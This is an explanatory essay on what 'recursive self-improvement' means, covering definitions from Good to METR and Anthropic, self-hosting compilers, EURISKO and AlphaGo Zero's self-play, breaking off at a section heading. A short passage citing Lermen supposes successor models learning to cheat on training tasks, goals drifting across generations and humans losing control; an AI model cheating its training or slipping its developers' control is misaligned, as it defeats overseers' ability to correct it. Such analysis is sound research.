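# Where Recursive Self-Improvement Ends and Ordinary AI-Assisted Progress Begins

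## What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI improving AI so that each improvement helps produce the next. The idea dates from the 1960s and the phrase from about 2001, and both originally referred to machines far beyond any that existed. Since 2025, AI companies have used the phrase to describe their own daily work, in which AI models write much of the code behind later models. Writers now apply it both to a programmer using a coding assistant and to a machine that designs its successor without human help. Some of the disagreement over whether RSI has begun is therefore about what the term means.

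### How companies make an AI model

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It shows the model enormous amounts of text and other data, compares the model's predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. Later rounds of training reward the model for finishing tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests.

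Most of the human work happens before and after the training run. A researcher has an idea, such as a different mix of data or a training rule that should give a better model for the same computation. Engineers turn the idea into code, and others collect and filter the data. The team then tests the idea in experiments, often small training runs that hint at what a full-sized run would do. If the results hold up, the company commits thousands of chips to the full run, evaluates the finished model for ability and safety, and releases it. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, reading the results, choosing what to try next).

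AI now helps with every one of these steps, though unevenly. It is furthest along in coding. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs. Favaro and Clark also report that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. For data, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, think it plausible that models already create better training material for their successors. In evaluation, models grade other models' answers. AI also helps fit software to new chips. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, told investors in November 2026 that a Claude model had done this in three days, when it once took dozens of engineers months, according to a transcript by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). AI was weakest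 at coming up with ideas, and in June 2026 Favaro and Clark still saw large gaps in Claude's performance when it had to choose goals for itself.

Much of this help comes from agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an agent as a model that runs in a loop, observing the state of its task and acting through tools until some condition stops it. The scaffold is the program around the model, including its instructions, tools and memory. Both people and the agent can edit the scaffold without retraining the model. An evaluator must also determine whether a change is an improvement. The evaluator may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person.

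Fast progress in AI doesn't prove that AI is causing it. AI progressed quickly over the past decade, even though no model could do useful research for most of that time. Genewein and colleagues split the decade's growth into three factors. Each year, computation per dollar rose about 1.5 times, spending on hardware rose about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training computation a given level of capability requires, improved about threefold. Together these multiply to roughly eleven, which they round down to ten. A model that does research can raise algorithmic efficiency directly, but it affects the other two indirectly, such as through better chip designs or higher revenue.

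Every definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) below starts from a feedback loop, in which a system's output later becomes an input to the same system. RSI depends on whether the AI being developed has started to help develop AI.

### Good's argument and the origin of the phrase

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked as a statistician with Alan Turing's wartime code-breakers, published the founding argument in 1965. His three-sentence argument, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasons, such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the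 last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control, a condition that many quotations omit.

Good's premises don't justify the word "unquestionably". They imply that the machine can design a better machine, but not that the better machine will find the next step as easy. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that an explosion need not happen if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short. Good also starts with a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so his argument doesn't directly apply to weaker systems that make human researchers faster. Nothing in it requires a program to edit itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good as describing a feedback process in technological development, which could involve many machines and the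 people around them.

The phrase came later, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI risk at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sources disagree about when he introduced it. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham's June 2026 survey of six decades of terminology, credits a 2007 book chapter. His later paper with eight co-authors calls the origin unclear and points to 2001 and 2008, while *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 2001 and 2007.

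The earlier date, 2001, is right. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), dated 15 June of that year, has a glossary entry that describes "seed AI" as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". The 2007 chapter repeats this phrase almost word for word. The 2001 text also uses "recursive self-enhancement", so the wording had apparently not settled.

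That glossary entry lists self-improvement and recursive self-improvement separately, so "recursive" was supposed to add something. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* says that recursive improvement expands a system's capacity to improve, while ordinary improvement only makes it better at its task. A translation program that learns more vocabulary has improved. If it also became better at designing translation programs, and used that skill on itself, the improvement would be recursive.

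### Four families of definition

In a 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that everyone uses the term to mean some feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models, but people disagree about how much feedback is required. They distinguish those who accept any feedback at all, those who require enough to make growth speed up, and those who require the process to run by itself. A fourth usage, in which a system rewrites its own thinking machinery, should be treated separately.

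**Any feedback.** Some people use the term for any feedback in which AI contributes to its own improvement. METR counts Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and the discussion site LessWrong among them. Willison's blog has a tag for the subject, which he defines as "when AI systems help train their successors". In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI that merely helps speed up AI research. This usage is attractive because such feedback already exists, anyone inside a laboratory can see it, and it marks a real change in how companies build models. But the definition excludes almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost every technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement. Engineers have designed computers on computers for decades, for example. By this definition RSI began long ago, so knowing that it is happening doesn't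 help predict what AI will do next.

**Feedback strong enough to accelerate growth.** METR cites Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about language-model training and who reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback that produces super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues call the same property "self-sustaining acceleration", which they define as the condition in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training computation, don't grow. They keep "intelligence explosion" for something much more extreme, in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time.

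*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws nearly the same boundary. In its account, ordinary acceleration becomes self-amplifying when a small gain in AI's research ability produces enough further research productivity to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next discovery. The system may include human researchers and whole organisations, so human involvement doesn't rule out recursive self-improvement. This family of definitions suits forecasters. METR, for example, says it cares about RSI because it wants to know whether capabilities will grow faster than they have been growing. However, this property has to be estimated, because nobody can observe it directly by looking at a laboratory.

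**Full autonomy.** Favaro and Clark use the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that "we are not there yet". They are concerned about control, and argue that the ways people secure, monitor and shape AI systems matter much more once those systems build their successors. That concern applies at any speed, and their definition sets no condition on speed. Others don't require full autonomy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* instead uses the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI that performs much of the work with limited human direction. Its definition allows the AI to depend on human infrastructure, provided that whoever makes the claim specifies how much people are involved, and where.

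Clark (2026) himself distinguishes two definitions in *Import AI 460*, an issue of his newsletter from the same month as the essay. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously. He gives this a 60 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028. In the "prosaic" version, AI laboratories see a compounding speedup in their own productivity. He believes this has started at Anthropic, citing an eightfold rise in merged code among other things, but calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

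That evidence does not show the compounding that the definition requires. This requirement places prosaic RSI with the accelerationist definitions, where each gain has to raise the rate of later gains. The increase in merged code shows only that output rose. Even accelerating output could have a simpler explanation, which is that companies train models on ever more computation and the engineers benefit each time. Clark's data directly support only feedback in the broad sense.

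**A system that rewrites its own thinking.** Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects that people now say RSI whenever AI automates AI research, whereas Yudkowsky, writing in 2008, meant an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on, or "rewriting your own source code in RAM". Lermen's example is an AI that notices its working memory is too small for research and directly enlarges it. Today's models cannot do this. Their weights are as opaque to them as to everyone else, and a model may well recognise that its memory is poor without knowing how to fix it. An automated researcher would instead work roughly as human researchers do, by curating data, tuning settings, building better training tasks and watching the scores.

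Lermen thinks direct self-editing would give very short feedback loops and very likely lead to a fast takeoff, a sudden rise far past human ability. He expects automated research to be slower and thinks it might derail, for instance if a new generation of models learns to cheat on training tasks that a less capable generation designed. An AI that understood how its own preferences were encoded might manage to preserve them while changing everything else. An AI that instead trains an opaque successor would have the same trouble instilling the right goals that its human makers had, and the goals could drift with every generation. Lermen expects humans to lose control in either case.

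As a claim about the term's history, this is only partly convincing. Yudkowsky's 2001 entry does list self-understanding next to recursive self-improvement, which supports Lermen, but Good's argument, which Yudkowsky built on, does not require self-understanding. Lermen also quotes the LessWrong wiki, which defines RSI as "making improvements on one's own ability of making self-improvements". A company's automated researchers could meet that definition without understanding any of a model's weights, and METR puts LessWrong's definition in its broadest category of usage. Lermen's substantive point still holds, because editing a mind one understands is a different process from producing a successor one does not understand.

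Researchers who build agents hold a milder version of the self-rewriting view. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) counts a system as performing RSI when it modifies itself, keeps the change, and uses the updated version both for later tasks and for further modifications. The system includes the scaffold, so an agent that edits its own code can qualify even if its weights stay fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds the test of whether the retained change alters how the next improvement is made. An agent that saves notes under a rule it never changes would fail this test.

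Chen and colleagues draw yet another line, between "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, and "open-ended" RSI, in which it also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they collected on self-improving AI fall on the bounded side.

Several of these disputes stem from the word "self". When one Claude model writes code for the next, the next is a different set of weights, so on a strict reading nothing has improved itself. Genewein and colleagues use "self" in a "purely structural way", to describe a loop in which AI feeds into AI, without implying an individual that works on its own mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also says explicitly that recursive improvement does not imply one AI rewriting itself. The structural reading seems more workable for present systems, since the strict one would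 exclude even a model that designed and trained its successor from scratch.

Two imaginary laboratories show how much the remaining definitions differ. In the first, people choose every experiment, but their models make them so productive that progress keeps speeding up with the same staff and chips. This is self-sustaining acceleration by Cunningham and colleagues' standard, but it isn't RSI by Favaro and Clark's because people still direct the research. In the second, models design and train their successors with no human help, but each generation takes longer than the last because the easy discoveries have already been made. This fits Favaro and Clark's definition exactly, even though progress isn't accelerating.

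### The label in 2025 and 2026

The phrase moved from speculation into company announcements in June 2025. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that existing tools would help OpenAI build better AI, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He conceded in the same sentence that this was different from a system autonomously updating its own code. Fortune (2025) stressed that he was talking about researchers who use AI. By choosing the word "larval", Altman granted that recursive self-improvement had not yet arrived but implied that it would develop from this early stage.

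By May 2026, the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) was fashionable among investors and founders. A TechCrunch article, *RSI is the new AGI* (2026), reported that two start-ups had named themselves after recursion and that many more mentioned RSI in their plans. The article's main complaint was that RSI had become as hard to define as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's older term for roughly human-level AI.

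Anthropic's essay followed in June. The education company DeepLearning.AI wrote in a similarly titled article, *RSI Is the New AGI*, that the phrase "erupted on social media". OpenAI announced that it saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab. Sceptics pointed to the gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole enterprise. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick thought Anthropic's essay contained some navel-gazing, some marketing and a lot of sincere belief.

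Anthropic's "not there yet" and OpenAI's "early signs" may both accurately describe the state of the technology. Anthropic meant full autonomy, while OpenAI's phrase is easy to satisfy if any feedback counts as recursive self-improvement.

People have not used the term more precisely since. In September 2026 OpenAI published two pieces on the subject in one day, one of which did not spell out the acronym, and Willison remarked of RSI, "I think it's their new AGI". In November Brown told Anthropic's prospective investors that gains in computing efficiency could come faster "as we approach recursive self-improvement", by which he meant Claude finding such gains entirely by itself, a threshold that nobody has crossed. Yet Clark, also at Anthropic, applied the term to fairly routine software engineering when he wrote in *Import AI 482* that a benchmark for tuning code on Huawei chips would help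 China do "its own form of RSI".

Academic work has grown as quickly. Chen and colleagues found that 74 percent of the papers they gathered appeared in 2026, although their sampling favours recent work. The METR researchers, however, stopped using RSI as a technical term.

### The disputed cases and the proposed criteria

Four cases test where the boundary lies. The oldest is the compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a processor can run, and that can also translate its own source code. The second is systems that learn from themselves, either by playing games against their own copies or by training on text they generated. The third is agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. The fourth is engineers at AI companies using the current model to build the next one. All four contain a feedback loop, so all four meet the broadest definition.

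People who want to exclude some of these cases usually apply one of three criteria. The first is a closed loop, in which the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review. The second is the absence of humans, which is stricter because people who review nothing may still choose the goals and supply the evaluator. The third is compounding, which requires each gain to raise the rate of later gains over repeated cycles.

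## Why does a compiler that compiles itself not count?

An optimising compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, and makes the resulting program faster, for instance by moving a calculation out of a loop when its answer never changes. Since a compiler is itself a program, its developers can write it in the language it translates and then run it on its own source code. Programmers call such a compiler self-hosting. When it compiles itself, it produces a new copy, sometimes a faster one.

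Taken literally, a compiler that compiles itself is a program improving itself. Self-hosting compilers have done this for decades without causing runaway improvement, so either recursive self-improvement is old and harmless, or the term requires something these compilers lack.

### One compiler, built three times

A self-hosting compiler can't produce its own first copy, because there is no copy to run yet. The build process for GCC, a widely used free compiler, therefore starts with whatever compiler the machine already has. *Makefile Targets*, a page of GCC's documentation, describes the default procedure, which builds the compiler three times from the same source code. The existing compiler builds stage 1, stage 1 builds stage 2, and stage 2 builds stage 3.

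Suppose the existing compiler is crude and produces slow programs, while GCC's source code contains a good optimiser. Stage 1 has the good optimiser but runs slowly because the crude compiler translated it, and it takes 100 seconds to compile GCC. Stage 2 has the same optimiser but runs faster because stage 1 optimised its code, and it compiles GCC in 80 seconds. When stage 2 compiles GCC, it applies the same optimisations to the same source code as stage 1 did, so stage 3 is identical to stage 2. Stage 3 and any later copies also take 80 seconds.

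GCC's developers rely on this. The build can compare stages 2 and 3, and according to GCC's installation guide, a mismatch normally indicates a potentially serious bug. A working compiler should turn the same source code into the same output regardless of which compiler built it. Its speed doesn't affect the quality of its output. The 20 seconds saved benefit every user but don't help to find the next gain.

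Developers can gain a little more speed from self-compilation by profiling the compiler. They can build a copy of GCC that counts how often its own instructions run, have it compile sample code, and use the counts to rebuild the compiler. In tests on an old version, this made compiling C programs about 7 percent faster. This is feedback in the broad sense, since the compiler's behaviour shapes the next copy, but the optimiser still uses only the techniques its programmers gave it.

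Yudkowsky pointed out a loophole in 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance. Imagine a compiler that has more optimisations available than it has time to try. If it ran faster, it would try more of them, so its next copy would be better and would try more still. Yudkowsky supposed that the first round makes the compiler 20 percent faster and that each gain leads to another a fifth as large. The total then goes from 20 percent to 24, then 24.8, and never passes 25, because 20 / (1 − 0.2) = 25. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives a similar sequence for an optimiser run on itself, with gains of perhaps 20 percent, then 3 percent, and nothing after a few more rounds. Both men made up their figures as illustrations, and in both examples the gains shrink to nothing.

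### Spending the coupon or reinvesting it

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, uses a story about money to explain what the compiler lacks. A man earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. His friend urges him to take advantage of compound interest, so he buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends that too. He insists that this is recursion because he used his earnings to raise his earning power, but he did so only once. After t years he has earned 100,500t dollars instead of 100,000t, so his total earnings still grow in a straight line that is only slightly steeper.

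Now suppose that he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the coupons. His holding, y, grows at a rate that depends on its own size:

dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y = 0.04y

The solution is y = 100,000e^(0.04t), or 100,000 × 1.04^t if he reinvests once a year. The holding and its coupons double about every 18 years. After fifty years the coupons have risen from $5,000 a year to more than $35,000, whereas they would have stayed at $5,000 if he had spent them all.

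Yudkowsky describes recursion as replacing y = F(t), where the total depends only on elapsed time, with dy/dt = F(y), where the current total determines how fast it grows. If F multiplies its input by a constant A, the first equation gives a straight line, y = At, and the second gives exponential growth, y = e^(At), ignoring the constants that set the starting point.

This is more an illustration than a derivation. F is a total in the first equation and a speed in the second, so A changes from dollars per year to a percentage per year. A loop in a process isn't enough to justify the second equation. Something must also do the reinvesting, as the man's standing habit does in the story. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later identified the key issue in Good's argument as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is the same idea applied to cognition instead of bonds.

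### The push from outside

A rising curve doesn't prove that anyone is reinvesting. If a man buys a $100 bond paying 5 percent every year and doesn't reinvest the interest, his income rises by $5 each year. A graph of his total earnings would bend upwards, but only because he keeps buying bonds with new money.

To tell the two cases apart, Yudkowsky imagines that the man unexpectedly receives $10,000. If he goes on buying one $100 bond a year, the windfall makes no lasting difference to his earnings. If he habitually invests half of any money he finds, the windfall directly raises his earning power. The same test works for technology if we raise a system's capability from outside, keep everything else the same, and see whether it starts improving faster. The result can be a matter of degree. A man who invests a tenth of a percent of everything he earns has real, sustained feedback, but so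 little that it would take ages to notice.

The compiler fails this test completely, because replacing stage 1 with a correct copy that runs a thousand times faster would not change stage 2. GCC's developers in effect run the same test when they compare stages 2 and 3, and they want to find no difference.

Chip design is harder to judge because engineers use computers to design faster chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years, and it would be recursive if faster chips sped up chip design. Yudkowsky used the eighteen-month figure, and applied it loosely to computing speed as well. He guessed that the doubling time would rise only to nineteen months if Intel's engineers had nothing but computers from 1998, and fall only to seventeen if they had sealed computers from 2018 that revealed none of their technology. As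 far as he knew, computing power was not what held the engineers back.

Then he imagined researchers who are themselves software, running on the chips they design, along with the rest of the economy and with robots fast enough to keep up. He called this unrealistic, and also not very interesting, because it makes minds faster without making them smarter. But it shows strong feedback clearly. Let s be the speed of computers, so that in the ordinary world s = e^t in suitable units. Human brains run at a constant speed, so it doesn't matter whether t counts calendar time or the time researchers spend thinking. For researchers who run on chips it matters a great deal. If y is the time they have experienced, chip speed is now e^y. Chip speed is also the rate at which they experience time, so

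dy/dt = e^y

which has the solution y = −ln(C − t) and reaches infinity at a finite date, C. The arithmetic is easier to see in doublings. The first takes eighteen months. The next also takes eighteen months of the researchers' time, but they now run twice as fast, so the calendar shows nine. The one after that takes four and a half, and the whole endless series fits into three years.

Physical limits would end this long before infinity, as Yudkowsky says. A stall in chip technology would still take as much of the researchers' own time as it would take of human researchers' time. But if they were running at 64 times human speed when a ten-year stall began, it would end in about two months of calendar time. The outside push of giving them chips from six doublings ahead, without any new knowledge, would immediately make their progress 64 times faster in calendar time. Yudkowsky concludes that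 "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers."

This model makes the doubtful assumption that chips improve exponentially with the time researchers put in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related claim, that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of systems every eighteen months. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, this claim rests on a misunderstanding. If keeping up that pace took more and more engineers, a fixed team that only worked faster would improve chips more slowly than Yudkowsky's equation predicts.

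Yudkowsky had also invited anyone from Intel to correct him about the real engineers, and readers of the post objected. One commenter said that processors had become so complex that people could design and check them only by simulation, and that 1998 hardware could never simulate a large research chip of 2008. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines and spend more on computing, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. A former Intel employee who had worked in process engineering, which works out how to manufacture smaller components, thought Yudkowsky's specific claim was wrong. He guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster.

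The first commenter showed that chipmakers depend on modern computers, but not that better computers would speed up their work. A restaurant would close without electricity, but doubling the supply wouldn't double the number of meals. The former employee's estimate is stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, because it concerns what happens when the computers get better. Even he cautiously assumed that manufacturing processes would develop no faster, since much of that work consists of physical experiments. Because the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, a large improvement in computers would, on that assumption, speed up design only until manufacturing held it back. These are all guesses from 2008, and nobody has done the experiment. They suggest that Yudkowsky underestimated the feedback in chip design, but they don't show that it was strong enough to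 drive Moore's law.

### Engelbart's tools and Lenat's EURISKO

Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, set out to build tools that would help people build better tools. His aim was to augment human intellect, which he defined as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions (quoted in Nielsen 2015). He had in mind a whole way of working, not a set of isolated tricks. Hanson suggested that Engelbart would have been a good candidate to take over the world through the compounding gains from tools that make tools, but he didn't.

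In *Engelbart*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls Douglas Engelbart "insufficiently recursive" and gives two main reasons. The first is that most of the work of thinking is invisible. Cutting and pasting text is much better than retyping it, but the computer still leaves the brain to come up with good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20 percent would really be 2 percent. The same would apply to the creative work of inventing the next computer tool.

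The second reason is that most of the progress Engelbart used came from other people, who supplied his chips and the electricity to run them. If a group makes only 1 percent of the progress it depends on, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up overall progress by half a percent.

Hanson found it hard to believe that modern computers had made office workers only 10 percent more productive than their predecessors in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that a jump in productivity, even of 50 percent, mattered to his argument only if it led to tools that produced further jumps. His factor of ten is a supposition, and he admits to inferring a lot from a single paper by Engelbart. Still, his argument implies that someone would have to measure how much of the time saved belongs to the work that produces the next tool.

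Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics to describe how much of one gain carries over into another. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits each split causes. Yudkowsky's use of it was the forerunner of the threshold conditions that economists now apply to AI research. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another of his 2008 posts, recounts how in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago withdrew the last control rod from their reactor in small steps. For most of the day, the radiation rose after each step and then levelled off. When k reached 1.0006, the radiation began doubling every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have died away. The compiler with a time limit has a k of 0.2, and Yudkowsky put Engelbart's tools well below 1 too.

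Yudkowsky warned that the comparison is inexact. A reactor repeats the same event, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. Because each improvement has to be new, k for a self-improving program could change over time, and could fall as the easy ideas run out.

That seems to be what happened to EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. EURISKO worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". Some of its heuristics suggested new heuristics and could be applied to any rule in the program, including themselves. For example, "investigate extreme cases" led to "investigate cases close to extremes". Lenat put most of his conceptual effort into a language in which the rules could alter one another without constantly breaking. EURISKO designed circuits, and it became champion at Traveller, a war game in which players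 design fleets of spaceships, without having fought a human before.

Unlike a compiler, which never changes its own optimiser, EURISKO rewrote the rules it used to rewrite its rules. But its changes led to fewer and fewer useful changes until it stalled, and Lenat couldn't restart progress by pruning the heuristics. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat had his own theory of what was missing and went on to build Cyc, a huge collection of knowledge that people entered by hand. Whatever the cause, EURISKO comes close to the definition of RSI as a system that rewrites its own thinking, but fails the definition that requires improvements to compound.

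### Getting better at getting better

Yampolskiy sorts such programs into three levels. Self-modification changes a program's code without making it better at anything, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. Self-improvement makes the program better at its task, usually by tuning it towards a fixed goal, and the returns soon diminish. A recursively self-improving program "gets better at getting better", meaning that each version must be better than the original at producing future versions. This process can replace the original algorithm with a completely different one several times. In 2015 he knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

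The compiler belongs on the middle level, as does any system that improves only because someone gives it more resources. A program that buys more memory of the kind it already has will perform better, but Yampolskiy doesn't count this as recursive, because the program is no better at improving itself. To count, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

He also writes that a true RSI system is theorised not to be subject to diminishing returns. That criterion is too strict, since every physical process eventually meets a limit and no real system would qualify. He seems to allow for this when he says there may be an upper bound on how many useful rewrites any system can make. A more workable test is whether the gains compound, and for how long.

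### The claim that it has always been recursive

The discussion so far covers only the program, but the system that might improve itself could also include its programmers. GCC has improved a great deal over the years because people used the compilers they had to write better ones. Together, a compiler and its programmers do find new optimisations, and they use each version to help make the next.

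Tim Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, applies this reasoning to civilisation as a whole. He says Good's argument requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, not an ultraintelligent machine, and that people together with their machines already form such a system. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Programs already find errors in code, test it and reorganise it, and compilers let programmers use languages that manage memory for them. Tyler expected machines to take over the rest gradually, with humans reviewing their code less often as confidence grew. That prediction has held up well, since Claude now writes much of Anthropic's code and an automated reviewer checks it. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang took a similar view in The New Yorker in 2021. According to the blog post *Until Its Time Comes*, his position is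 that recursive self-improvement happens to human civilisation as a whole and not to individuals.

Tyler also had a good objection to the Intel test. He agreed that giving Intel's staff better computers would make little difference, but said this was the wrong thing to measure, because Intel's chips also help the people who write its design software, the people who make its other equipment, and everyone who puts useful knowledge on the internet. A fair test would be to give everyone in the world better computers at once. The effect on chip design must then be larger than the month or so that Yudkowsky guessed, though nobody knows how much larger.

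Yudkowsky's answer was partly about words. He granted that humanity is growing explosively compared with the rest of the biosphere, but he wanted to know whether a machine could do the same compared with humanity, and he thought using one name for both would only confuse people. More substantially, he argued that culture and tools have changed while the brain, which makes the discoveries, has stayed much the same. He couldn't rule out civilisation just because it consists of many people. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he wrote that it matters little whether a system is one agent or a hundred, as long as it behaves coherently from the outside. His case against Tyler therefore has to rest on how strong the feedback is.

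François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, turned Tyler's observation against the idea of an explosion. He argued in 2017 that science is already a recursively self-improving system and hasn't exploded. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, an interview, he says that when one part of such a system improves, another part gets in the way. He says the soaring number of published papers measures the resources science consumes, not its progress. *The Singularity is not coming*, a post on his website, argues that scientific progress is linear, even though scientists build on past results and the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He expects a self-improving AI to stagnate in the same way.

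Whether progress is linear depends on how one scores discoveries, and there is no agreed unit. Chollet's comparison also leaves out improvements to the researcher. His scientists get better tools and more colleagues, but their brains stay the same, so science is more like engineers using computers than like researchers that run on them. An AI that improved the researcher itself would remove that limit but not others, such as slow experiments, where his argument about bottlenecks still applies. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes the same point with evolution. A fitter species has a larger population and so more chances of a beneficial mutation, and even mutation rates evolve, yet evolution has never led to runaway improvement.

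Hanson's objection was the most awkward for Yudkowsky because it concerned the definition of "recursive". If the word means accelerating growth, then any given system, even one with sped-up researchers, might not be recursive. If it means a loop of growth factors in which each encourages the next, a system could be recursive without accelerating, and Hanson knew of such loops. Yudkowsky replied that he instead meant the step from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y). Hanson pointed out that a system either takes that step or doesn't, so it made no sense to call Engelbart "not recursive enough".

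Hanson was right about this, and the mathematics supports him. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, considers a machine that improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its own intelligence. The feedback never stops, but each further gain in intelligence adds less speed than the one before. After time T, the machine's intelligence has grown only about as T log T, which is slightly faster than linear growth. Yudkowsky also said that a loop of this kind can stall for a billion years if F is flat or bounded. Taking the step therefore settles very little, because most of what he wanted "recursive" to convey depends on the shape and size of F. The outside push is useful because it measures these directly.

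People draw the boundary in different places. Yampolskiy calls the partnership of scientists and their improving software "indirect" recursive improvement, and says one can't really speak of self-improvement while the scientists remain unenhanced. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses RSI "very inclusively", even where humans still do almost all the work. But it also describes a series of systems, each better than the last at AI research. A self-hosting compiler doesn't fit even that description, because stage 3 is no better than stage 2 at designing compilers or at anything else.

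## Do self-play and training on self-generated data count?

In self-play, a program learns from games against itself, and as it improves, its games become better training material. A language model can do something similar by writing problems or answers and training on the best of them. These loops achieve more than a self-hosting compiler, whose third copy is no better than its second, because each version's output changes the next version. Some of the gains have been very large. But in nearly all of these loops, people chose the learning method and the test of success, and both stay the same however good the system becomes. Most of these loops are therefore recursive only in the broad sense that they are feedback loops.

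### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. That version had learned partly from records of expert games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started from random moves and trained without any human games.

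AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are worthless at first. Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulated lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search favours moves that it has rarely tried or that the network rates highly, and it uses the network's forecasts to judge the positions it reaches. The moves it selects are usually much stronger than the network's own first choice. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.

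Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller for each position:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's forecast of it. For each move a, π(a) is the probability the search gave it and p(a) is the probability from the network. (A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large.) The first term shrinks as the forecast approaches the real result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's, so the network learns to produce without a search what previously required one. The next search starts from this better network and looks further ahead, and the cycle repeats.

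The first full run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should win about 75 percent of the time.

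AlphaGo Zero's published learning curves climb steeply and then flatten. It went from random moves to beating AlphaGo Lee's level in a day and a half, but a longer run of several weeks, with a bigger network, ended only about 1,450 rating points above that level. The better player produced better training games, but the gains didn't accelerate. A head start didn't help much either. AlphaGo Master, which according to DeepMind (2017) had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie, used the same algorithm together with human games and hand-designed features. It finished at a rating of 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. This comparison gives no sign that an early lead compounds, though it wasn't a controlled test, since the hand-designed features may have held Master back.

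### What stayed fixed

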